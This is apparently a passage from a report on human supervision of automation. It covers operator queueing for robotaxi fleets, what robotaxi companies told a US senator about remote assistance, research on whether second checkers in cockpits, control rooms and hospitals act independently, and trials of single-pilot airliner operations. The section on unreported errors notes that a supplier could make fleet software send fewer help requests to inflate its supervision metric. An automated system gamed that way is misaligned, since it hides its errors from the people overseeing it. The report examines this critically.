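5. At three minutes each, an operator who is busy 84% of the time gives help 0.279 times a minute. Each of the 11 vehicles therefore gets help once every 11 ÷ 0.279 = 39.4 minutes. It runs for 30 of those minutes and receives help for three, so it waits for the remaining 6.4.

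The formula predicted that ten vehicles would be moving, but with queueing included the average is 8.4. Some waits are also much longer than average. The operator is already busy when about four calls in five arrive, and roughly one call in eight waits for more than a quarter of an hour.

When two operators share the fleet, the second step changes. Once two or more vehicles have stopped, both operators are working and clear them twice as fast as one would, so the multiplier is 0.05 from the second stopped vehicle onward. The weights then total 3.045. No vehicles are stopped 33% of the time, exactly one is stopped 36% of the time, and two or more are stopped 31% of the time. On average, 0.36 + 2 × 0.31 = 0.98 operators are busy, and the fifth step gives a wait of 0.6 minutes.

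| Vehicles | Operators | Share of time each is busy | Average wait | Wait for the last vehicle if all stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 44% | 1.4 min | 12 min |
| 8 | 1 | 66% | 3.3 min | 21 min |
| 11 | 1 | 84% | 6.4 min | 30 min |
| 11 | 2, with 5 and 6 vehicles of their own | 44% and 52% | 1.7 min | 15 min |
| 11 | 2, sharing all vehicles | 49% | 0.6 min | 13.5 min |
| 100 | 12, sharing all vehicles | 75% | 0.2 min | 22 min |

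If the company wants to keep its operator below the 70% level, it can assign at most eight vehicles. Whether a wait of 3.3 minutes is acceptable depends on where the vehicle is stopped, because a wait that is only a nuisance in a parking bay may be a hazard in a traffic lane.

The table also shows why companies like shared pools. Vehicles wait almost three times as long when two operators each have their own vehicles as when they share, because one operator can be idle while the other has a queue. But an operator in a pool has to work out each vehicle's situation from scratch. If this adds much to the three minutes, the advantage shrinks.

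The waiting time used in Cummings and Mitchell's formula depends on fleet size, which is what the formula is meant to calculate. The 6.4-minute wait of an 11-vehicle fleet gives a limit of about four vehicles, while the 1.4-minute wait of a five-vehicle fleet gives a limit of nearly eight. The largest fleet that stays within the limit calculated from its own wait is six vehicles, before allowing for any delay in noticing. Six is a cautious answer because the formula counts a vehicle's time in the queue as time the operator spends on it, when the operator is working on another vehicle.

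### When many vehicles stop together

The queueing calculation assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently of one another. If so, 11 vehicles with two operators would all be stopped at once for about one minute in 15 years. But a power cut, a flooded road, a bad map update or a lost data connection can stop them all at the same time.

If all 11 stop at once, a single operator needs about 33 minutes to restart them, and the last vehicle waits 30 minutes for help. Two operators can split the work, but vehicles still wait six minutes on average, ten times what the calculation predicted. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if help still takes three minutes, restarted vehicles keep running, and whatever stopped the vehicles did not also cut the operators' link to them.

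Large pools are especially exposed to simultaneous stops. In the table, 12 operators with 100 vehicles give the shortest ordinary wait, about 11 seconds, although each operator covers more than eight vehicles. Random calls even out in a big fleet, so the company can run it with less spare capacity. When all the vehicles stop together, the calls no longer even out, and the last vehicle waits 22 minutes.

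This has already happened on public roads. In March 2026 a system failure at Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, affected at least 100 vehicles in Wuhan, according to ChoZan's *China's Robotaxi Market*. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) linked a brief regulatory halt to a mass vehicle failure that month. It also reported that two other companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, had still added hundreds of driverless cars during the year.

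Some clustering is predictable, since requests may rise with rush hour or rain, and a company can run the calculation for its worst hour instead of its average one. For an event that stops the whole fleet, the number of vehicles per operator matters more than any average. The company can then either pay for operators who are idle on most days or make sure that a vehicle can wait safely without an operator.

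### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. Waymo gave the most useful numbers. Its *Advice not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Some of those vehicles will be parked or charging, so this is not quite a crewing ratio. Waymo withheld the official ratio from its letter to the senator as confidential.

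The published figures put an upper limit on how much help the vehicles receive. Seventy agents working around the clock would supply 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so its agents can spend an average of at most about 106 seconds on each. The true figure must be lower, since agents spend part of their shifts waiting for requests. The website Human Progress concluded from the same ratio that the vehicles handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input. That seems right, but the ratio doesn't show whether the vehicles handle those situations correctly.

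An outsider also cannot work out whether 70 is enough without knowing the frequency of requests, which all seven companies refused to disclose, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The frequency also changes quickly. Motional, one of the seven, told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and cause about 6% now. The right ratio may therefore change from one software version to the next.

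Waymo's agents answer requests and do not watch the traffic. When a vehicle meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a free agent who is certified for that type of request. The vehicle keeps driving itself in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. Agents typically answer within seconds and then return to the pool. Because they are certified for different types of request, they form several pools rather than one. Only a senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. About half of Waymo's agents work in the United States, so at most about 35 of the 70 can belong to that team. A cluster of incidents in one city could overload the team while agents elsewhere were idle.

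Other companies work in broadly similar ways:

- Tesla's software assigns staff to vehicles from a queue of help requests. As a last resort they can drive a vehicle themselves, at up to 10 miles per hour, and for that time the operator's fan-out is one.
- Zoox tracks how busy its staff are. If they are overloaded, it can bring in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. The last option is the only one that still works when all the staff are busy.
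- Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Aurora's rule changes the purpose of the queueing calculation. If a vehicle can always reach a safe place without help, a long wait costs money and blocks a parking space, so the company can choose its staffing mainly on cost. If the vehicle sometimes stops in a live lane, the length of the wait affects safety. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped vehicle onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, which suggests that the company considers such a stop possible. At the time of its letter, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

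When staff must watch continuously because a vehicle might need them within a second or two at any moment, neglect time is close to zero and the formula gives a fan-out of about one. Someone who watches three vehicles in turn is looking away from each for two thirds of the time. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the rule. Waymo has about 14 times as many vehicles per person, but it does not expect its agents to watch continuously, and a quota like China's makes most sense for people who do. The difference in ratios therefore doesn't show that one country is 14 times as strict as the other. In the United States, the senator's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

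### Errors that no machine reports

Fan-out and queueing calculations start from a request for help or a visible stop. A robotaxi that fails to detect a road closure sends no request and does not stop, so it adds nothing to the operator's workload. Its neglect time appears long because it seldom requests help, so a supplier can raise the calculated fan-out by making the software send fewer requests, even if it drives no better. Strictly, neglect time ends when performance becomes unacceptable, even if the machine has not requested help, but measuring it that way requires someone who can tell that the machine is wrong.

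The calculations also treat every completed interaction as a success. The senator's office cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A queueing model would count this as an answered request. The vehicle followed the agent even though all seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice.

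A company that wants its operators to catch unreported errors has to include checking time in the workload. Suppose the operator with five vehicles also spends 30 seconds checking each of them every ten minutes. The checks take up 25% of the operator's time, on top of the 44% spent answering requests, for a total of about 69%. The operator is then close to the 70% level with less than half as many vehicles as the basic formula allowed. Even with these checks, an error that begins just after one can go unseen for almost ten minutes.

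## Testing whether a second person is an independent check

A company whose lone operator misses too many errors may put a second person on the same checks. The benefit depends on how often both people miss the same error. Researchers have measured this in simulated cockpits, control rooms and hospital wards since the 1990s, and the second person has usually helped less than they would if the two people missed errors independently.

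### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose each person misses a fault with probability p, and whether one misses it doesn't affect whether the other does. Then both miss it with probability p². If p is 0.1, one checker lets through 100 faults in every 1,000, and a pair lets through 10.

Usually, though, some misses have a cause in common, such as a frozen display that both people read. Call the share of such misses b. Both people miss those faults together, with probability bp. Each person's other misses have probability (1 − b)p and are still independent, so:

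both miss ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause (b) | Probability that both miss, for p = 0.1 | Faults missed in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 53 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 100 |

Engineers call this the beta-factor model and use it for duplicate pumps and valves, but it works equally well for two people or two computer programs. Adding checkers does not reduce failures that come from a shared cause. At b = 0.5, a third person lowers the total only from 53 to 50, because the remaining 50 faults are invisible to anyone who reads that display. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, point out that duplicate components rarely fail independently, since the same outside loads may act on both, although a duplicate generally still lowers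 the risk.

Two people can miss the same faults even if they never meet and share no equipment, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose nine faults in ten are obvious to everybody and the tenth is so well hidden that nobody finds it. Each person misses 10% of faults, and so does the pair. Each person's overall miss rate doesn't show whether they miss the same faults, so anyone testing a crew has to compare the two people's results fault by fault.

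Unlike pumps, people also know that they have a backup. If they put in less effort because of it, each misses more than the share p of faults they would miss alone, and a large enough increase cancels the benefit of the second person. Let d be the share of faults that each member of a pair finds. The pair does no better than one person alone when (1 − d)² = p, which means d = 1 − √p. Alone, the same person would find 1 − p, or (1 − √p)(1 + √p). The second person therefore adds nothing once each member's detection rate falls to 1 ÷ (1 + √p) of their solo rate.

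| Faults that one person finds alone | Drop in each person's performance that cancels the second person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 99% | 9% |

The benefit of a second checker is therefore easiest to lose on tasks that one person already does well. The table also assumes that the two people's misses are otherwise independent. If their misses have common causes, a smaller drop is enough to cancel the benefit.

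### Ninety-six crews and an unreliable assistant

Skitka's NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* tested whether a second person prevents omission and commission errors. Nearly all earlier research on these errors was on people working alone. Either result was plausible, because people often perform better when others are present but also often make less effort in a group.

Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. Each crew flew four simulated flights on a computer. The pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map. An automated aid announced these events and said what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions, such as to respond to a gauge that was normal. Skitka had told everyone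 that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six false instructions. Crew size had no significant effect on either number.

The first figure is a miss rate of 31%. If two people had each missed events independently at that rate, the pair would have missed about 10%, or 0.57 events out of six. With 48 crews of each size and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, a drop that large would be about three and a half times the standard error, so the experiment would almost certainly have revealed it. A drop of a third could easily have gone undetected. The result is therefore strong evidence against full independence, but much weaker evidence that the second person was useless.

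Skitka also ran an experiment with 80 students working alone, and its results help explain why pairs did so badly. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. The gauges were easy enough to read, but students with the aid tended to wait for it. In a pair, both people may be waiting for the same aid, which gives their misses a common cause. The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

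The experiment with pairs also compared three kinds of training. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to. Skitka told the third group to verify every instruction and taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | False instructions obeyed, out of six |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
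| Lesson on the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the lesson made a significant difference, but it did not reduce omission errors. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which had no effect.

People who obey a false instruction might have looked at the gauges and trusted the computer more, or they might never have looked. To test this, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which the computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. The students knew how reliable each source was, and they generally followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that commission errors happen mostly because people don't look. If so, a second person who has to read the gauges before anyone acts should help more than one who is only available to consult.

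The pairs in Skitka's experiment were not a very good model of a professional crew. While monitoring, the co-pilot had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who spotted something had to speak up and persuade the pilot in time. Airline pilots, unlike students, also train to cross-check each other.

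In a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center, professional pilots made the same kinds of error in a flight simulator. All of them flew in two-person crews, so the study shows that a second professional doesn't eliminate these errors. Without solo pilots for comparison, it can't show how many errors the second pilot prevented.

### People check less when someone else is checking

Skitka counted a crew's errors but did not record how often each person looked at the gauges. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin recorded this because they suspected social loafing, which is making less effort on a task because someone else shares responsibility for it. Social loafing was already known from other tasks. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, which Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did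 alone.

The Berlin experiments simulate the control room of a chemical plant. Software diagnoses the state of a reaction chamber and announces its next action, such as lowering the temperature. The participant can accept this or click on two readings to check it. The participant must also order chemicals, which takes mental arithmetic, and exchange coolant, so each check takes time away from these tasks.

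Domeinski and colleagues first found in 2007 that people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process made fewer checks and ran a higher risk of missing failures. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, got the same result with 46 participants. Neither team compared two people's combined performance with one person's. That comparison matters because two people who each make somewhat less effort can still do better than one.

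Cymek, Jahn and Manzey compared monitoring alone with monitoring in pairs in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Thirty-six people, nearly all students, each watched the software make 144 decisions over 48 minutes. Half worked alone. The others met a partner at the start and learned that they would share the monitoring and that only the team's result would count. Partitions separated the workstations, and partners were not allowed to talk. A full check of a decision by either partner counted for both.

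| | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 112 | 78% |
| Each person in a pair | 85 | 59% |
| The pair together | 125 | 87% |
| Two independent people, each checking 59% | 120 | 83% |
| Two independent people, each checking 78% | 137 | 95% |

The first three rows are results, and the last two are the formula's predictions. Each person made a quarter fewer checks when working in a pair. The pair still made somewhat more checks than one person working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

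The last two rows show that the pair covered slightly more than two independent people would have at the same reduced level of effort, so there is no sign that partners were skipping the same decisions. The whole shortfall from 137 came from reduced effort, so better partitions or separate displays would not have recovered it.

The pairs' advantage also almost disappeared by the end of the session. Pairs were ahead in the first two of 12 blocks, but then people working alone improved with practice while people in pairs checked slightly less. A 48-minute session can't show what would happen over months of night shifts, but the trend is discouraging. The software never made a mistake during the experiment, as is normal with reliable automation, so participants saw nothing that would have made them more careful.

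A manager is unlikely to learn about social loafing by asking the crew. In questionnaires that Cymek and colleagues gave out afterwards, people in pairs did not report significantly less motivation or sense of liability than people working alone. They knew that they shared responsibility for the monitoring, but apparently did not notice, or did not admit, that they were doing less of it. Cymek and colleagues cite Karau and Williams, who argue that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect the outcome. One careful person can usually check a machine's decision completely, so a second person may reasonably feel that their effort is unnecessary.

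*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which Cymek then tested a remedy. Some participants worked alone and some in teams. Half of the teams expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team's performance. Members of these teams found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. Members of the other teams expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone, found about as many failures, and together did better than one person.

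This result is encouraging because the remedy costs little. The remedy worked somewhat less well in the study by Manzey and colleagues, where the prospect of individual feedback reduced the effect. It probably also depends on people believing that they will get the feedback, so the benefit is unlikely to last at an airline or plant that promises feedback and never gives it.

### When one person checks after another

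In the Berlin control room, both people checked at the same time, but inspectors often check one after the other. The second inspector may then know what the first concluded, and each knows that the other exists.

Blinding, which means hiding the first result from the second checker, stops the second checker from copying that result or drifting towards it. But it does not stop a checker from relying on a colleague. In the 2016 Berlin experiment, partitions hid the partner's work completely, and people still checked a quarter less. To prevent this reliance, an organisation has to measure each person's checking or keep people from knowing which items somebody else will check.

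A machine that checks first has a similar effect. In a later experiment by Cymek's group, people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects when they had been told that a competent robot had already checked the boards, according to Gizmodo's *Study humans slack off when working with robots*. Factories commonly have software do the first inspection and a person catch what it misses. That person is likely to look less carefully if the software has a better reputation.

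In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) gave people a routine error-checking task at different positions in a chain of checks. Redundancy either strengthened or obscured people's sense of accountability, depending on how the chain was arranged. Accountability could make people more accurate and lead them to spend longer on the task. A designer therefore can't conclude much from the number of checkers without also knowing who is accountable for a missed fault.

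### Sagan's argument that redundancy can reduce safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons that apply to any crew.

An added component can cause the others to fail. In Sagan's example, an extra aircraft engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Boeing concluded from this kind of analysis that a 777 with two engines was at lower risk of a serious accident than one with three or more. Among guards, the corresponding danger is that one is working with the attackers.

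People may also leave the work to each other, which Sagan calls social shirking. He argues that engineers overlook this because the backup parts in their calculations are not aware of one another.

Finally, an organisation may use up the extra safety by taking bigger risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 after two rubber seals in a booster joint failed in the cold. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer worried about the first seal, and its managers wanted to postpone until a NASA official reminded them of the second. Nobody had properly considered that the cold would stiffen both. Historians disagree about why the launch went ahead, but on Sagan's account, having a second seal encouraged the managers to approve a launch in conditions that made both seals unreliable. A robotaxi company would make the same mistake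 if it added a second person to check for errors and then doubled the number of vehicles because two people were watching.

Sagan illustrated social shirking with a model in which one guard is 75% effective and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off each guard's effectiveness, so the guards' combined effectiveness eventually collapses. Bunn's (2004) reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that this collapse disappears if each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value.

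| Guards | Each loses 15 percentage points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15% per added guard (Bunn) | Each loses 5% per added guard (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In all three versions, a second guard helps, so this part of Sagan's argument gives little reason not to go from one person to two. It applies more to an organisation that responds to every incident by adding another signature. Bunn finds the version that multiplies more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't think that guards become useless at six. But he admits that no public data show which curve is right, and that adding guards can do harm in other ways. For example, a site might put more guards on each shift by making the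 existing ones work longer hours, which would leave them all tired.

Bunn also describes ways that extra guards can help. Guards who expect to lose may run away, and reinforcements could persuade them to stay and fight. A larger force can also follow a two-person rule, so that nobody is alone with something dangerous. This differs from using a second person to catch mistakes, because it works if that person is willing to object to sabotage, even if they would overlook a subtle error.

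Later papers in the same journal only partly supported Sagan. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of the three mechanisms. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought an earlier article had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguished between failures that spread from one component to another and failures in which an outside cause affects both. The distinction matters for crews because separating two pilots stops one from passing on a wrong diagnosis but does nothing about a faulty sensor that both read.

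When many reviewers miss a fault, their number alone doesn't show why they missed it. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the fault. That may be right, but if all the reviewers had compared the spacecraft with the same wrong drawing, they would have missed the fault however conscientious they were, whether there were ten of them or 100.

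### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best evidence from everyday work, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. In an independent double check, each nurse confirms details such as the patient, drug and dose without hearing the other's answer.

The older results are mixed. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 1998 study in which a second check caught 95% of dispensing errors, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites what it calls a classic comparison of single and double checks on hospital medicines, which found only a small difference, with 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines after single checks and 2.12 after double checks. In a randomised simulation reported in *A randomized controlled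 trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018), pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses but still missed many.

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found only nine studies outside healthcare, from aviation, chemical manufacturing and laboratory psychology. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them.

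*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, March 2026) reports the most informative trial so far. The 82 nurses, from two children's hospitals, took part in two-hour simulations with deliberate errors in the medicines. They worked in pairs and did both single checks and enforced independent double checks, in random order. The third column of the table below applies the p² formula to the single-check results.

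| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Two nurses, if fully independent | Two nurses, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 89% | 78% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63% | 86% | 83% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 93% | 67% |

Overall, adding a second nurse produced about half the improvement expected from two independent checks. Experienced nurses came close to the full improvement, but double checking made no significant difference for early-career nurses, whose estimated result was slightly worse than with a single check. The confidence intervals are fairly wide, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between the two groups.

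Social loafing explains part of it. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker of a pair. By a rough calculation from these figures, they would find about 58% of errors as first checker. The pair found 67% in total, so the second nurse caught only around a fifth of the remaining errors, which suggests that the second check was weak too. The trial's abstract gives no reason for this. The remaining errors may have been the hardest, or the second nurse may have trusted the first.

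Double checks on real wards are less independent than those in the simulation. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes an earlier study in which observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to children. Policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses performed one about 1% of the time, and in 93% of cases they shared information while checking. These shared checks were not associated with fewer or less serious errors. Where policy left the decision to nurses, however, the doses they chose to double-check had fewer errors. Nurses may have asked for help at the right moments, but those who asked may also differ in other ways from those who didn't.

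The hospital's records would not have revealed the problem, because nurses had almost always done what looked like a double check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, makes the same point about documentation in general, and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. In the 2026 trial, an independent check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. These findings seem to fit Norman's remark that the most dedicated workers will defeat a safety rule that gets in the way of their work.

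Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks routinely and let nurses decide when they need one. As evidence, Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths over 40 months. The result for errors is less reassuring than the result for deaths, because the unit counted errors that staff reported, and removing the second nurse removes one of the people who might have noticed an error and reported it.

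Westbrook also writes that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. This must refer to each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together found more errors than single nurses. The case against routine double checks therefore rests on their cost and on how nurses perform them in practice, not on any finding that a real independent check is useless. The question is still open in Britain, where Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) sets out a feasibility study of removing unnecessary double checks.

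In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match one item against another than when they had to analyse the information. The experiment didn't compare pairs with people working alone, so it doesn't show how much the second person added, but it does support having people check independently when two of them must share a task.

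### Design choices

Someone who has decided to pay for a second checker can improve the odds of getting an independent check:

- Measure each person's checks and tell them the results. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, teams beat individuals only when members expected individual feedback.
- Have both people record an answer before they compare. Independent pairs outperformed collaborating ones on the rail task.
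- Give the second person the original readings and require them to look. Skitka's students chose sensibly between a computer and a gauge when they had both in front of them, but often followed the computer without looking at the gauge.
- Teach people about omission and commission errors. A lesson of this kind reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment, while a "Verify" label had no effect. Omission errors need another remedy.
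- Avoid telling an inspector that a reliable machine has already passed the item, given how the circuit-board inspectors responded.
- Reserve double checks for the few actions that justify the time, and put experienced people on them. When a hospital required them for most doses, nurses almost never did them independently, and in the 2026 trial only experienced nurses benefited.

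## Judging whether one pilot can fly an airliner alone

Manufacturers have proposed two ways to fly a large airliner with fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one of the two pilots sleeps during part of the cruise. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board from departure to landing. If the pilot at the controls collapses, an eMCO flight has a second pilot who can be woken to take over, but on a single-pilot flight the aircraft itself or somebody on the ground has to land the plane.

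### What the proposals would save

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*. On the longest routes, airlines carry a third and sometimes a fourth pilot, so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. If one pilot could fly alone in cruise, two pilots could take turns resting and the airline could operate these routes without the extra pilots.

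Manufacturers took the idea to EASA. Airbus presented eMCO in December 2022 as an ambition for long-haul flights. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Embraer and Dassault among the companies that European researchers consulted.

The savings from eMCO are uncertain. In their study for EASA, Rutten and colleagues reviewed an airline's costs by category and found that eMCO would leave most of them unchanged, while new equipment, procedures and training would have to be paid for. They assumed that legislators would not extend pilots' maximum duty hours for eMCO flights, and found no sign of plans to do so. Longer duty hours might produce savings, so the commercial case depends partly on a change in working-time rules.

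Pilots already fly some jets alone. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists many small jets that regulators have certified for one pilot, including the HondaJet and the Pilatus PC-24. But regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because an accident kills fewer people. In 2026 the FAA also withdrew exemptions that let pilots fly some Cessna Citations alone.

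### A simulator experiment with one pilot and with two

The 1981 task force on airline crews doubted that any practical experiment could isolate the effect of crew size. NASA and the FAA later tried to do so, and Bailey, Kramer and colleagues published the results in 2017. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, faced six kinds of failure in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Some flights had the usual two pilots. On others, one pilot was resting when the failure began and had to come back, much as in eMCO. On the rest, one pilot flew alone throughout.

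Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and they rated the safety of the flight and their own performance significantly lower. The pilots knew how many people were in the cockpit when they gave these ratings, so the crews' actions are more informative.

One of the failures was the loss of both engine-driven generators, which supply most of an airliner's electricity. This failure occurred six times in each of the three arrangements. Pilots with nobody beside them started the checklists later because they had to fly the aircraft and work on the problem by themselves. One lone pilot landed at 200 knots without flaps, the panels that extend from the wings to let an aircraft fly slowly. A 737 normally lands at about 140 knots, and landing at 200 takes much more runway.

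The second pilot therefore helped with some of the work, but not all of it. No crew managed the cabin pressure in any of the 18 runs, whether it had one pilot or two. If even one pilot in five had known what to do and spoken up, the chance of all six two-pilot crews failing would have been only about 7%. Nearly all the pilots probably had the same gap in their knowledge, and a third pilot with the same training would have had it too. Better training or a clearer alert would help more than a larger crew.

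Every flight in the experiment landed safely. Supporters of smaller crews can fairly cite this, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. Six safe landings out of six are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a lone pilot crashing up to 39% of the time after a double generator failure.

The cockpit also put the lone pilots at a disadvantage, because Boeing designed it for two. The results show what happens when an airline takes a pilot out of a present-day 737, but they can't show how a lone pilot would manage in an aircraft designed for one.

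### How the European researchers tested eMCO

The study for EASA was broader. It began in late 2022 and ended with a set of reports in June 2025. Researchers led by the Dutch national aerospace centre listed the situations a crew has to handle, from a routine radio call to a fire on board. For each, they compared a normal two-pilot cockpit with one where the second pilot is asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey with 6,300 usable replies from European pilots, and two sets of simulator trials.

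The researchers studied sleep, fatigue and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator, and normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator. In the version of eMCO they tested, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up, recover and take a briefing.

The lone pilots had too little to do in ordinary cruise, which fits the comfortable workload ratings from the A320 trials. Rutten and colleagues report that 80% of the crews described high fatigue during the solo period. The pilots flying were bored throughout, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The trials had few participants, so the percentage is only a rough guide. A lone pilot has no colleague to talk to when drowsy, and if they doze off, nobody is watching the aircraft.

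### How often a pilot becomes unfit to fly

The European reports give rates of pilot incapacitation that differ by a factor of ten. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites an American study for a rate of up to 0.45 in-flight medical incapacitations per million flight hours. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite the same study for a rate of 0.45 per 10 million.

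The higher rate is correct. The Flight Safety Foundation also gives it per million hours, and the briefing note *In-flight Pilot Incapacitation (OGHFA SE)* gives the equivalent, 0.045 per 100,000 hours. The American researchers found 39 airline pilots who became unable to perform any duties between 1993 and 1998, and another 11 who could still perform some.

If airlines operated 1,000 eMCO flights a day, each with two solo periods of 150 minutes, pilots would fly alone for a total of about 1.8 million hours a year.

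| Kind of incapacitation | Cases per million hours | Expected cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total, from the American study | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Total, with the mistaken unit | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| Sudden and total, if every pilot were aged 55 to 64 | 0.06 to 1.04 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Subtle or partial, from the European survey | About 2,000 | About 3,700 |

With the correct unit, a lone pilot would collapse roughly once a year, rather than about once in 12 years with the wrong unit. The true rate may be half as high, because the American rate probably counts a collapse of either pilot and only one of them is flying. The range for older pilots is wide because Roelen and colleagues base the lower estimate on death rates in the general population and the upper one on hospital admissions.

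In the survey in the last row, pilots reported noticing a subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is thousands of times the rate of total incapacitation. The survey didn't define "subtle incapacitation", and the replies probably include ordinary tiredness. Pilots' unions helped to distribute the survey, so people who objected to flying alone may have been more likely to answer. But even if only one report in 100 described a serious case, partial incapacitation would still be far more common than total incapacitation.

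### Replacing the colleague who notices

In a two-pilot cockpit, each pilot can detect the other's incapacitation. Roelen and colleagues report that pilots learn to strongly suspect it when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one while the aircraft is straying from its normal path. A pilot can also ask the other questions and notice sweating, a change in skin colour or an illogical input.

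A second pilot is an imperfect safeguard, because a confused pilot may insist that nothing is wrong, which makes it hard for the other to take over. In the American study, seven flights were seriously affected and two of them ended in non-fatal accidents, even though airliners had at least two pilots.

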